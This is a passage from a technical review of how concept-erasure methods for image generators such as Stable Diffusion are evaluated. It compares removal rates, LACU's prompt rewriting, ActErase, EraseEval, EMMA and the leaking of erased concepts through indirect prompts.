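With only five seeds, some prompts will pass by luck. A prompt that produces the target 60% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of producing it on at least four of the five seeds. In the main test, the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced harmful content in 76.8% of images from the filtered prompts, although each prompt had reached at least 80% during selection. The "before" count should therefore use new images, because the images used for selection overstate how often the original model produces the target.

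The filter also depends on the detector. Ren and colleagues used Q16, a general classifier for unsafe images, both to select harm prompts and to score the erased models. If Q16 gives false alarms on some harmless scene, prompts for that scene will look highly effective, and every erasure will appear to fail on them. This may partly explain why they found harm to be among the hardest targets to remove. ESD, for instance, left detectable harm in 50.7% of images but the celebrity in only 2.2%. Their own explanation, which could also be true, is that people can describe harm in countless ways, while most methods accept only a few words as the target.

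A prompt's effectiveness depends on the generator. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the nudity prompts produced nudity in only 17.4% of images before any erasure, though they were still about three times as effective as I2P's prompts.

### The removal rate

When the original model draws the target only some of the time, the count after erasure says little by itself. Ren and colleagues therefore also use the removal rate:

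removal rate = 1 − (images with the target after erasure) / (images with the target before)

If a model generated the target in 184 images before erasure and 20 afterwards, the removal rate is 1 − 20/184, or 89%. A rate of zero means the target appears as often as before, and a negative rate means it appears more often.

ESD's results on nudity show the difference this makes. After ESD was applied, 12.0% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.8% from Stable Diffusion 3 still contained nudity. The original models had produced nudity in 81.0% and 17.4% of images, so the removal rate was 85% on the older generator and only 21% on the newer one.

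Dividing by the earlier count already corrects for much of the effect of ineffective prompts, so filtering them out shouldn't greatly change the comparison between methods. Ren and colleagues checked this with nine of the methods. They calculated each method's result on all the prompts and again on only the effective ones, then correlated the two lists. The correlation was 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity, where 1 would mean the two lists rise and fall exactly together.

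The percentages behind these correlations are labeled "removed", but they mostly match the share of target images that *remained*. For example, EMCID is listed at 98.9% for harm, although its detection rate was practically the same as the original model's. The mix-up doesn't affect the correlations, because subtracting every figure from 100 leaves them unchanged.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. Some agreement is built in because effective prompts supply a large share of the target images in the full set. Three of the nine methods also removed very little nudity on either set, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the better methods change places, as a few did. SLD, which steers the model during sampling, was slightly ahead of UCE and ESD on all nudity prompts and slightly behind both on the effective ones. For SEGA, another sampling method, the share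 of nudity that remained rose from 38.8% to 58.4%. For harm, the order of the methods hardly changed. The filter is a reasonable way to save computing time when telling methods that work from those that don't, but it is less reliable for ranking methods that perform similarly.

### How far the scenes reach

Ren and colleagues ran each method with its official code, so the erasures probably didn't use the template scenes, which therefore count as held-out. However, the removal test used only four templates for each named concept and five concepts per category, or 20 prompts per category. On Stable Diffusion 3, the detection rates after erasure for celebrities, characters and objects are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each was calculated from only 28 images. The harm and nudity prompts are much more varied, but in those categories someone has to judge what to delete.

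### Later work

Later studies still test what the in-prompt score was meant to test, but they tend to use other methods. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compares captions of the original and erased models' images. *Mosaic* (2026), which erases several concepts at once, lists everything in the prompt apart from the targets and asks a vision-language judge whether each item appears in the image. Moon and colleagues had done much the same in 2024. In the Iron Man example, such a judge would check for the fireworks and the lake separately, so the tester would learn which, if either, had disappeared. *Mosaic* still uses CLIP, but to compare the image with "a photo of" the target, and a low score is the goal.

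Many evaluations still don't test this. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), studies usually measure retention by CLIP score on 10,000 or 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and most of those captions have little to do with the erased concept. The paper proposes testing closely related concepts, which can show whether erasing one character harms a similar one, but not whether the fireworks remain in the image.

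## Rewriting the whole prompt in LACU

A fixed anchor replaces the target in every scene, including some it fits poorly. LACU (Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning) instead has a language model rewrite each prompt separately, then uses the image generator to select among the rewrites. The first version appeared in December 2025, and a 2026 revision added the selection step.

LACU uses these pairs only to train the erased model. It tests the model on separate prompts that name the target and were not used in training. These test prompts have no edited partners, so LACU's evaluation is not a paired-prompt test, although its training pairs look suitable for one.

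LACU is for developers who receive removal requests one after another. Its main experiment erases ten targets in sequence: Pikachu, Brad Pitt, dogs, golf balls, Van Gogh's style, apples, Spider-Man, Lionel Messi, cartoon style and bananas. Each erasure starts from the model the previous one produced. Damage therefore accumulates, so the developers look for edited prompts that change the model as little as possible.

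### Writing the candidates

For each target, a language model writes 100 source prompts. It then writes ten candidate edits of each, with instructions to keep the scene and exclude the target. Training uses 100 of the resulting 1,000 candidates.

The December version asked GPT-5 for only one edit per prompt. Source prompts had to be four to ten words long and use everyday vocabulary, with the target clearly visible in the frame. The visibility requirement helps avoid prompts that rarely produce the target even in the original model. The edited prompt had to keep the sentence's structure and replace the target with something plausible in that scene, even if it belonged to a different category. If nothing suitable existed, GPT-5 was to remove the target and leave the rest unchanged.

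The replacement for "dog" depends on what the dog is doing. The language model changed "A Dog swims in the lake" to "A duck swims in the lake", but it replaced the dog with a child in the prompts about playing with a ball and riding in a car. It could have rewritten the whole sentence, but in these examples it changed only the subject.

Two of LACU's examples for the target "apple" show why a single anchor can be awkward. In one, the apple is a logo on a laptop, and in the other, it is a fruit sliced on a board. Replacing "apple" with "pear" would make sense for the fruit but would be strange for the laptop, where a different logo would change the picture much less.

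A replacement that makes sense in the sentence can still change the picture a lot. The December instructions listed "An apple sitting on a beach" and "A person sitting on a beach" as a good pair, but a person is much larger than an apple and has a face, limbs and usually clothes. If the language model chooses a replacement only by how well it fits the sentence, it has no way to account for how much of the image will have to change.

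Replacements can also conflict with other targets when there are many. The same instructions suggested changing "Van Gogh style" to "cartoon style", but cartoon style was the ninth target. An image generator that had learned to answer Van Gogh prompts with cartoons would then have to stop drawing cartoons. The developers don't report whether this caused trouble, but a language model that sees only one target at a time can't avoid such conflicts.

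### Letting the generator choose

To compare the candidates, LACU measures how differently the generator responds to each one and to the source prompt. It gives the generator the same noisy images twice, once with each prompt, and calculates the mean squared difference between its noise predictions:

d(source, edited) = mean over *z* and *t* of ‖ ε(*z*, source, *t*) − ε(*z*, edited, *t*) ‖²

Here *z* is the noisy image and *t* is the step. LACU keeps the candidate with the smallest *d*. The developers call *d* the score-prediction distance because "score" is a technical term for a rescaled noise prediction.

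A pair of prompts with a small distance *d* should require only a small change to the model. LACU trains a copy of the generator so that its response to the source prompt matches a frozen copy's response to the edited prompt. The two copies are identical when training starts, so the initial training error on a pair is the same squared difference that *d* measures. Choosing the smallest *d* therefore selects the pair with the lowest initial error.

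The distance also penalises unnecessary changes to the scene. If two candidates replace the apple with a pear and one also moves the board outdoors, that one will normally be further from the source prompt. But *d* is a single number that doesn't separate changes to the target from changes to everything else. A candidate that keeps the apple and changes the lighting could score the same as one that removes the apple and keeps the lighting.

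*Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (Liu and Soatto, 2024) provides some independent evidence about what such distances capture. Liu and Soatto used Stable Diffusion to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. They generated images with each text from the same starting noise and averaged the squared difference between the two noise predictions along the way. Over seven sets of human ratings of sentence pairs, the results had an average rank correlation of 65.4 with the ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. CLIP's text embeddings scored a similar 67.0.

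When Liu and Soatto used only the first step, where the image is still pure noise, the correlation fell to 53.0, and comparing the finished images directly gave 51.3. A selection rule based on this kind of distance should therefore sample several noise levels.

It may also be unreliable for some kinds of edit. On pairs of single verbs, the generator's distance had a correlation of −14.3 with human ratings, so it did not show which verbs were similar. If the same is true of whole sentences, LACU's rule could favour an edit that changes the action over one that preserves it.

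### Results after ten erasures

LACU reports three main measures, each a share between 0 and 1. All of them rely on a vision-language judge's yes-or-no answers.

- *Unlearning* is the share of images from prompts naming an erased target in which the judge does not find that target.
- *Related retention* is the share of images from prompts for similar concepts, such as Squirtle and Charmander after the erasure of Pikachu, in which the judge finds the requested concept.
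- *General retention* is the same share for a fixed set of unrelated concepts.

After all ten erasures, the choice of edited prompt had a clear effect:

| How the edited prompts were chosen | Unlearning | Related retention | General retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's direct replacement | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Ranking by CLIP | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Ranking by the generator's own distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
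| No language model | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Compared with direct replacement, ranking by the generator's distance lowered unlearning by 3 points but raised related retention by 14 points and general retention by 11. Ranking by CLIP hardly improved retention. The advantage of the generator's distance more likely comes from measuring what training has to change than from capturing meaning better, since CLIP did slightly better in Liu and Soatto's comparison with human ratings.

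The version without a language model had the best related retention and matched the best general retention, though it removed the targets less thoroughly. So a language model isn't necessary for keeping the rest of the generator intact. Using one seems to make removal more thorough. Whether that justifies losing 7 points of related retention depends on the purpose, but it might when the law requires removing someone's face.

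The smaller differences could be due to chance. In the December protocol, each concept had 20 test prompts with eight images per prompt, so ten targets would give 1,600 images from 200 prompts. If all eight images from a prompt succeed or fail together, the margin of error on the 3-point difference between 0.92 and 0.95 is about 5 points. Chance is much less likely to explain the 14-point gap in related retention.

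A high unlearning score also means little without retention. In the December experiments, UCE ended the sequence with an unlearning score of 0.98 but a related retention of 0.05 and a general retention of 0.02, meaning it had stopped drawing almost everything. The accompanying text contradicts these scores by describing UCE as preserving the model perfectly and failing to unlearn. MACE's unlearning score instead fell from 0.99 after the first erasure to 0.29 after the tenth. Both methods were designed to run once, so the sequence was a harsh test for them.

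LACU's good retention also depends on two safeguards in the December version, one that rehearsed other concepts during training and one that penalised large changes to the weights. With neither safeguard, related retention after ten erasures was 0.28. Rehearsal raised it to 0.65, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.81 but reduced unlearning from 0.95 to 0.86. With both safeguards, a fixed anchor and a separate replacement for each scene performed almost equally: unlearning was 0.86 for both, related retention was 0.81 for the fixed anchor and 0.80 for the separate replacements, and general retention was 0.85 and 0.83 respectively. The effect of the prompt choice therefore depends on how well the rest of the training protects other concepts.

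The measures have two gaps. LACU gives no unlearning score for the original model, so a test prompt that never produced the target would count as a success. It also adopts the idea behind Six-CD's in-prompt CLIP score but compares the image with the full source prompt, including the target, so a target left in the image can raise the score. In a December trial of different training settings on four targets, the setting with the highest CLIP score (31.8) removed the targets from 82% of images, while the setting with the lowest (30.3) removed them from 93%.

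The developers checked their judge, Qwen2.5-VL, against conventional image classifiers and found that the judge was consistently right on images where the two disagreed. This supports using it for celebrities and styles, which most classifiers don't cover. The check can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the classifiers shared, because those wouldn't appear as disagreements.

### Whether a trivial rewording can win

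The source prompt has a distance of zero from itself, the smallest possible, but pairing it with itself would leave the model with nothing to learn. Replacing the target with a near-synonym comes close to this, so the ranking rule alone would favour edits that fail to remove the target, and only the instruction to exclude the concept prevents this.

That instruction leaves room for interpretation. "A sliced red fruit on a board" doesn't contain the word "apple" and keeps the scene perfectly, but the original model may well draw an apple. These invented figures show how the rule would treat it, using 20 images from the original model for each candidate:

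| Candidate for "a sliced apple on a board" | Distance from source | Images with an apple (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| "a sliced red fruit on a board" | 0.6 | 15 |
| "a sliced pear on a board" | 0.9 | 1 |
| "a sliced loaf on a board" | 1.8 | 0 |
| "an empty board" | 2.4 | 0 |

The rule would choose the red fruit. Training would then teach the erased model to answer a request for a sliced apple with a picture that usually contains one. The pear is the better choice here, but the distances don't show this.

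Liu and Soatto's results suggest that the danger is real. In their measurements, the words "puppy", "poodle", "dalmatian" and "pug" formed a tight group, well separated from the names of sea animals. If the target were "dog" and the language model offered "a poodle swims in the lake" as a candidate, its distance would probably be smaller than the duck's. Of the two December instruction sets, the one for anchors fixed in advance included an instruction to replace "puppy", "canine" and "German Shepherd" as well as "dog". The other, under which GPT-5 chose a replacement for each scene, did not.

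The risk of evoking the target by accident also depends on what the target is. The word "fruit" still brings an apple to mind, "a small white ball on the green" would suggest a golf ball, and "a masked hero climbing a tower" would suggest Spider-Man. Brad Pitt is harder to evoke, because a general description such as "a blond actor" fits many people.

LACU doesn't check for this directly, because none of its measures counts how often the original model draws the target from the chosen edited prompts, which is the top right cell of a paired test. The unlearning score gives some indirect reassurance, since a model trained mostly on trivial rewordings could hardly have reached 0.92. But if 20 of the 100 pairs for apples were trivial, the other 80 might still teach the model to avoid apples in most test prompts, and the score could stay high. The average could also hide one bad failure, since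 nine targets at 0.97 and a tenth at 0.47 average 0.92.

Both rankings removed slightly less than direct replacement did, perhaps because some of the closest candidates still evoked the target. But even without any trivial rewordings, favoring close candidates could have the same effect, simply because closer candidates change less. The scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A similar calculation can be used to keep synonyms out. The method in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also compares noise predictions, but it searches for the anchor that makes this quantity as *large* as possible:

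‖ ε′(target) − ε(anchor) ‖² + λ ‖ ε′(anchor) − ε(anchor) ‖²

Here ε is the original model's prediction, ε′ is the prediction of the model in training, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is small for synonyms, so maximising it steers the choice away from them, but maximising it alone would favour a completely unrelated concept. The second term measures how much the erasure has disturbed the anchor. Since erasure mainly disturbs concepts near the target, maximising this term favours the target's neighbours. For "garbage truck", the researchers want "moving van", not "waste collection vehicle".

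This approach also retained other concepts well. In tests that removed five kinds of object at once, a classifier's top prediction was not the erased object in 98.1% of images. For the five kinds meant to stay, the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions in 95.6% of images, down from 97.6% before erasure. Retention can therefore be good without the closest possible edit. The edit seems to need to be close to the original prompt but not equivalent to it, and LACU leaves it to the language model to avoid equivalence.

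A direct check would require relatively few images. Generating 20 images from the original model for each winning candidate would take 2,000 images per target, plus more whenever a candidate failed and the next closest had to be tried. LACU's December evaluation used about 10,000 images per model.

### The safe rewrites in ActErase

*ActErase*, from January 2026, also has a language model rewrite whole sentences to carry out an erasure. Its instructions are looser than LACU's in that they let the safe rewrite change the scene, but they are stricter about hints of the original content.

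Each of the ten captions for a target has to contain the exact concept word and no synonyms for it. This gives the captions a good chance of evoking the target, although it also makes them less varied. GPT-4 must then write the safe version of each "without using any synonyms or indirect references" to the harmful content. (In *ActErase*'s own terminology the safe prompt is the "source", so its labels are the other way round from those used here.)

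The method doesn't retrain the generator. It runs both prompts and records the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network. It then gives each activation an importance score under each prompt and marks the ones that satisfy

*I*(safe) ≥ τ and *I*(safe) < *I*(unsafe)

where τ is a threshold. These are activations that matter for the safe prompt but matter more for the unsafe one. In later image generation, the method replaces the marked activations with averages recorded from the safe prompt.

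This condition does not mention the target. If the unsafe caption describes a naked swimmer leaving the sea and the safe one describes friends laughing in a garden, the comparison will reflect the sea as well as the nudity. With ten pairs per concept, few other pairs are available to outweigh such accidental differences. LACU's ranking would tend to reject this edit, because changing the sea to a garden would add to the distance.

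The method still removed its targets effectively. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 665 to 6. Side effects were more noticeable with other removals. When the method removed several kinds of unsafe content together, the model almost stopped drawing people. When it removed cassette players, a classifier recognised other objects at only 38.5% of the earlier rate. The researchers attribute the missing people to the larger number of replaced activations. Rewrites that dropped the person along with the harmful content could also have contributed, but *ActErase* didn't compare different ways of writing the pairs, so its results don't show whether they did.

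The instruction for writing the safe version has a different weakness when the target is harmless. It tells GPT-4 to remove negative, hateful, violent, sexual or offensive content from the caption, but doesn't say what the target is. A caption such as "A church stands on a quiet hill" contains nothing to remove, so GPT-4 could follow the instruction with a trivial rewording such as "A beautiful church stands on a peaceful hill." *ActErase* tested ten objects but gives no separate instruction for them. After erasure, the classifier recognised churches at 4.2% of the earlier rate, so the church pairs can't all have had this fault. For chain saws, the figure was 22.2%.

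Instructions that name the target, ban synonyms and indirect references to it, and require the same scene would combine the better halves of the two designs. They would rule out "a sliced red fruit". Some edited prompts could follow these rules and still produce the target, because the original model can draw things the prompt doesn't mention. One of *ActErase*'s sample captions describes a swimmer emerging naked from the water. Deleting "naked" removes every reference to nudity, but a picture of a swimmer may still show enough bare skin for NudeNet to count it.

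## Prompts that evoke the concept without naming it in EraseEval and EMMA

Image generators often draw things that the prompt doesn't mention, as the swimmer shows. *Erasing with Precision* gives two clearer cases. When Masane Fuchi and Tomohiro Takagi removed Van Gogh's style with SPM, an erasure method that attaches a small trained module to the generator, they saw the same "starry night" problem that Kumari and colleagues had seen with Concept Ablation. Fuchi and Takagi also asked the original model for a musician playing the guitar in front of "a landmark of Paris", and it drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe.

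If the target were the Eiffel Tower and the source prompt placed the musician in front of it, a language model told to remove the tower could easily write "a landmark of Paris" instead. The new prompt would be grammatical and keep the same scene, but it would still evoke the tower.

This happens because generators learn from captioned images, and captions that mention one thing tend to mention its usual surroundings too. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, add that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words, so "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can produce much the same response inside the network as "horse". If an erasure only changes the response to the word "horse", those other words can still evoke one. In April 2026, *Beyond Text Prompts* still listed this as a weakness of methods that erase a concept through particular prompts.

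An indirect prompt evokes the target without naming it. ImplicitBench, an early collection from *Position* (2024), has more than 2,000 of them. Its prompt for a castle describes "majestic fortresses with their towering walls" found throughout Europe. Researchers who test erased models with indirect prompts usually don't pair them with edited versions. They give the same prompt to the original and erased models, and the target should be missing from the erased model's images.

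### How EraseEval gets its prompts

Fuchi and Takagi's test suite, EraseEval, dates from February 2025. One part uses prompts that name the target, another uses prompts that evoke it without naming it, and a third uses ordinary captions unrelated to the target.

GPT-4o writes the indirect prompts. Each must be 20 to 40 words long and refer to things strongly associated with the target without naming it. For Snoopy, a suggested phrase in the instructions is "the dog appeared in Peanuts". The original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, generates an image from the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini checks whether the target appears in it. If it doesn't, GPT-4o receives its failed prompts and tries again, up to five times.

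This procedure supplied the prompts for 11 of the 18 targets. The researchers wrote the prompts for the tench (a fish), the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, Pikachu and Homer Simpson by hand, and took those for Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Angela Merkel from ImplicitBench. They note that safety training can stop a language model from answering as instructed, but this probably doesn't explain why they wrote the tench prompts by hand.

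Keeping only the prompts that worked has the same purpose as Six-CD's filter for prompt effectiveness, but it may be much looser. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a check on a single image. If the check ran that way, weak prompts could pass by luck. For example, if every prompt GPT-4o wrote for a target evoked it in only 30% of images, the chance that at least one of five attempts would pass would still be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

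### The four metrics

The metric for indirect prompts is

M₂ = λ · cos( E(*x*), E(*x*′) )

where *x* is the original model's image, *x*′ is the erased model's image from the same prompt, and E is a CLIP-type image encoder. The factor λ is 0 if the target appears in *x*′ and 1 if it doesn't. A leak therefore scores zero however good the picture is, and a clean image scores its similarity to the original.

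λ becomes zero only if GPT-4o's caption of the image mentions the target and GPT-4o-mini confirms that it is there. Requiring both checks reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. If each check caught 90% of leaks independently, the two together would catch 81%.

The other metrics cover direct prompts and retention:

- M₁ applies the same zero rule to prompts that name the target. Clean images score the similarity between GPT-4o's captions of the two models' images.
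- M₃ is the erased model's CLIP score on ordinary captions divided by the original model's, with a ceiling of 1.
- M₄ does something similar for image quality. It uses CMMD, a measure of the distance between generated images and real ones, and equals 2 − (distance after / distance before), limited to the range from 0 to 1. It reaches zero when the distance has doubled.

EraseEval combines them with a geometric mean:

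M = (M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · M₄)^(1/4)

A zero in any metric makes M zero, which is stricter than an ordinary average. But in the published results, Fuchi and Takagi average each metric over all the targets in a category before multiplying, which removes much of this strictness. ESD's M₂ was zero for three of the four artists' styles. If M were calculated for each style separately, ESD would score 0, 0, 0 and 0.91, an average of 0.23, compared with the published figure of 0.64.

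The fourth root also reduces the effect of low but nonzero scores. If the other three metrics were perfect, an M₂ of 0.2 would still give an M of 0.67.

### Results for 11 methods and 18 targets

These are averages over the 11 erasure methods, calculated from the published category scores:

| Targets | M₁ (direct prompts) | M₂ (indirect prompts) | Highest M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 objects | 0.70 | 0.45 | Receler, 0.66 |
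| 4 artists' styles | 0.96 | 0.29 | SDD, 0.58 |
| 4 characters and logos | 0.96 | 0.58 | LocoEdit, 0.69 |
| 4 celebrities | 0.96 | 0.60 | SPM, 0.75 |

M₁ compares captions and M₂ compares images, so the two columns are on different scales, and a drop from 0.96 to 0.60 doesn't by itself mean that anything leaked. Scores at or near zero are easier to interpret because only the zero rule is likely to produce them.

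The gap between direct and indirect prompts is clearest for Van Gogh. Every method scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named him, but seven of the 11 scored exactly zero on the indirect prompts, and two more scored below 0.02. Eight methods scored zero on the indirect prompts for dogs, but most of them had also failed often when the prompt said "dog", so the indirect wording wasn't the main problem. The cat results better separate failures caused by indirect wording from failures that also occur when the concept is named. SPM scored 0.97 on prompts that named the cat and zero on those that only described it.

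Results also varied within a category. Three methods scored below 0.02 on the indirect prompts for Donald Trump, while SPM scored 0.76. For Emma Watson, the same three methods scored about 0.65.

### Whether similarity to the original image is a sound measure

EraseEval keeps an indirect prompt because the original model draws the target when given it, so the comparison image *x* should contain the target. A successful erasure then has to produce a different image, and M₂ penalises the difference. The penalty depends on the target, since removing a golf ball from a lawn changes a small patch, while removing Van Gogh's style changes the whole image. A score of 0.6 might therefore be excellent for the style but poor for the golf ball.

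A ruined image can also score fairly well on M₂. In Fuchi and Takagi's implementation, SDD badly damaged the generator, with an M₃ of about 0.34 and an M₄ of zero for styles, yet it had the best M₂ for styles by a wide margin. Its M₂ ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across all 18 targets, so a score in that range could come from either a careful erasure or a broken model. UCE's average M₂ of 0.58 for celebrities falls in that range. The geometric mean does reveal the damage to SDD, but only because M₄ is zero. M₁ does little to reveal it, since SDD's captions still scored about 0.94.

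Ineffective prompts cause the opposite error. If the original model rarely draws the target from a prompt, an erasure that changes nothing will produce nearly the same image and score close to 1. The highest M₂ in the study, 0.92, was for Greg Rutkowski's style, and the next highest were for the tench. The researchers had written the prompts for both by hand. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that the indirect prompts for characters and logos may also fail to reproduce the target accurately.

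M₂ also combines the share of clean images with their similarity to the original, which a developer would want to see separately. An average of 0.3 could mean that 40% of images were clean and closely matched the original, or that all of them were clean but looked nothing like it. Reporting the share of leaks separately would remove the ambiguity. Judging how well the rest of the picture was preserved requires a reference image without the target, such as one the original model generates from a well-edited prompt. That edited prompt is hard to write when the starting prompt is indirect, because there is no single word to delete.

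### How EMMA builds and checks its descriptions

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a later benchmark, counts the images in which a classifier detects the target, without using a comparison image. It tests five erasure methods on 206 targets: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and CVPR published it in 2026.

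It has two kinds of direct prompt. One uses the plain name, and the other fuses the name with a prefix, as in "cutecat". ChatGPT writes three kinds of indirect prompt:

- *Variants* are ten synonyms, nicknames or similar terms for each target, such as "kitten" for "cat". Celebrities and styles have none.
- *Short descriptions* are five single sentences that avoid the target's name.
- *Long descriptions* are expansions of the short ones. For most categories, the instruction was simply "Please make it more detailed."

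One description of a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". A description of Van Gogh's style mentions Arles, starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees. Most of these prompts define the target and give little or no setting. They can test whether the erasure works when the concept isn't named, but unlike source prompts, they can't test whether it preserves the rest of a scene.

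In the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers read 94 descriptions and chose the target of each from five options, including two visually similar to it and two random ones. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 100% for objects and 80% for artists' styles.

Readers can recognise a target from a description even when the generator doesn't draw it. Readers identified 93% of the celebrities in the check, but across all 50 celebrities the original model produced the right face in only 4.0% of images from short descriptions and 7.5% from long ones. Human checks of the wording therefore can't replace checks of the images.

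Unlike EraseEval, EMMA keeps descriptions that fail to evoke the target, so its results have to be compared with the original model's.

### Direct and indirect prompts in EMMA

EMMA reports the share of images *without* the target. Subtracting from 100 gives the share that still show it, here for objects:

| Model | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
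| with Concept Ablation | 83.5% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| with ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| with UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| with MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 92.7% | 56.0% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| with Forget-Me-Not | 94.2% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 78.8% |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when the prompt named them, but they still appeared in more than a quarter of the images generated from long descriptions. UCE was clearly worse than MACE on names but slightly better on both kinds of description. A test that used only names would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for a developer worried about descriptions. Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly removed the objects in any test, so we can learn little from their results about indirect prompts.

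The long descriptions seem to evoke the objects more reliably than the variants do, even in the original models. An edit that shares no important word with the source prompt can therefore still be a trivial rewording, and a worse one than replacing a word with a near-synonym, which is one of the risks in LACU.

The next table sets MACE beside the original model in all five categories and adds Six-CD's removal rate, the share of the original detections that disappeared:

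| Targets | Original, name | Original, long description | MACE, name | MACE, long description | Removed, name | Removed, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 76.8% | 1.4% | 29.5% | 99% | 62% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 97% | 68% |
| Artists' styles | 67.8% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 95% | 37% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% | 39.4% | 18.6% | 34.5% | 65% | 12% |
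| Brand logos | 42.7% | 15.8% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 76% | 34% |

MACE scores 93.1 out of 100 on EMMA's long descriptions of artists' styles, but the original model already scores 89.1 because it rarely draws the style from those descriptions. MACE removed only about a third of the little there was to remove. Wei and colleagues similarly attribute the high scores for celebrities to the original model's failure to draw the right person.

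Low starting rates also make the removal rate sensitive to false detections. If five percentage points of the style detections were false alarms both before and after erasure, the true rates would be 5.9% and 1.9%, and MACE would have removed 68% instead of 37%. The evidence that erasure fails on descriptions is strong for objects, where the original model draws the target most of the time, and weak for celebrities, styles and logos.

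The results for unsafe content have a different problem. ChatGPT had instructions to keep the long descriptions "indirect, subtle, and fully safe", but the classifiers still flagged 39.4% of the images that the original model generated from them. Some of these images may have been unsafe, and others may have been false alarms, which are also possible with Six-CD's harm prompts. False alarms would help to explain why MACE lowered the number of flagged images by only 12%.

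Even for objects, the classifier is less reliable after erasure. *EMMA* compared its labels with those of human annotators, using the number of labels in both lists divided by the number in either:

agreement = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

Agreement was 0.97 on the original model's images and averaged 0.68 on images from ESD, UCE and MACE. With two alternative classifiers, it fell further, to 0.51 and 0.37. Erasure may not fully explain the drop, because the original model's images all came from direct prompts, while the erased models' images came from both direct and indirect prompts. The measure also covers every object in the picture, so it doesn't give the error rate for the target alone. Still, given such a large drop, a difference of a few percentage points between two methods shouldn't decide which is better.

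### Horses without the word "horse"

EMMA's descriptions put the target's features into words. A prompt can also leave the target out completely and give only its surroundings, which is closer to what happens when someone edits it out of a scene. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this with four sets of prompts for each target:

- *Direct prompts* name the target, for example a horse.
- *Indirect prompts* contain only words that usually accompany it.
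- *Neighbour prompts* name related concepts, such as a donkey.
- *Control prompts* name unrelated concepts, such as a cactus.

The words in the indirect prompts come from LAION captions that mention the target, not from a language model. The researchers removed the target's name, its variants and common function words from the captions, then ranked the remaining words by how strongly they were associated with the target. For a horse, the list includes "jockey", "stable", "saddle", "racetrack" and "polo". They combined different words from the list into prompts and rejected any that contained the target's name or a listed variant. They tested the original and erased models on all four sets, using the same seeds for both.

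For the horse, Wang and colleagues also compared the CLIP text embeddings of prompts that named it with those of prompts that gave only its context. In a two-dimensional plot, the context-only prompts lay near the others and didn't form a separate cluster. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions can make them look closer than they are, so the images are better evidence. The original model drew a horse in 75.5% of images from the indirect prompts.

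After erasure, the horse was often easier to get from its surroundings than from its name:

| Model | Horse, direct prompts | Horse, indirect prompts | Neighbours retained | Controls retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SEOT | 18.5% | 38.5% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 33.5% | 81.1% | 97.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.5% | 23.0% | 71.4% | 100% |
| STEREO | 0% | 7.5% | 14.7% | 27.0% |

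SEOT changes the prompt's embedding during sampling, and the other three retrain the generator. With AdvUnlearn, horses appeared in only one in 40 images from direct prompts, but in almost a quarter of the images from prompts about jockeys and stables. STEREO nearly closed this gap, but it also removed most of the related animals and even the unrelated controls.

Indirect prompts work better for horses than for some other concepts. The original model drew the target from context in 96.0% of images for cats and 85.5% for bears, but only 27.0% for dogs and 9.5% for castles. ESD's 6.5% on castles is therefore weak evidence that it removed the concept.

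Part of the variation may come from the scoring. A CLIP-based classifier assigns each image one of 65 labels, which include "labrador" and "beagle" as well as "dog", so a picture of a labrador may count as having no dog in it. A picture of a castle may likewise be labelled "fortress" or "citadel". Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of only 0.55%, but they measured it on images of the other four main targets, which are much easier to tell apart than a horse and a mare.

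### Whether the damage to neighbours is unavoidable

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can remove a concept completely and keep its neighbours intact if the network represents them in overlapping ways. They define an overlap coefficient κ between 0 and 1, the share of the target's region inside the network that other concepts also occupy. They estimated it at 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". Their main result is

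γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where ε is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the target, γ limits the average change inside the network for prompts about other concepts, and L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the network's response changes.

If a prompt always produces a horse, lowering the probability of a horse from 1 to ε must change the network's response by at least (1 − ε)/L. If prompts about other concepts produce responses in the same region, the erasure must change those responses too, and κ measures how much of the region the prompts share.

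The second step relies on the strong, explicitly stated assumption that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. For "horse", that would be 81% of those prompts, even counting ones about teapots and volcanoes, which is hard to believe unless "other concepts" means only close relatives of the horse. The formula is better read as an explanation of why removing a concept degrades images of nearby ones than as a numerical limit.

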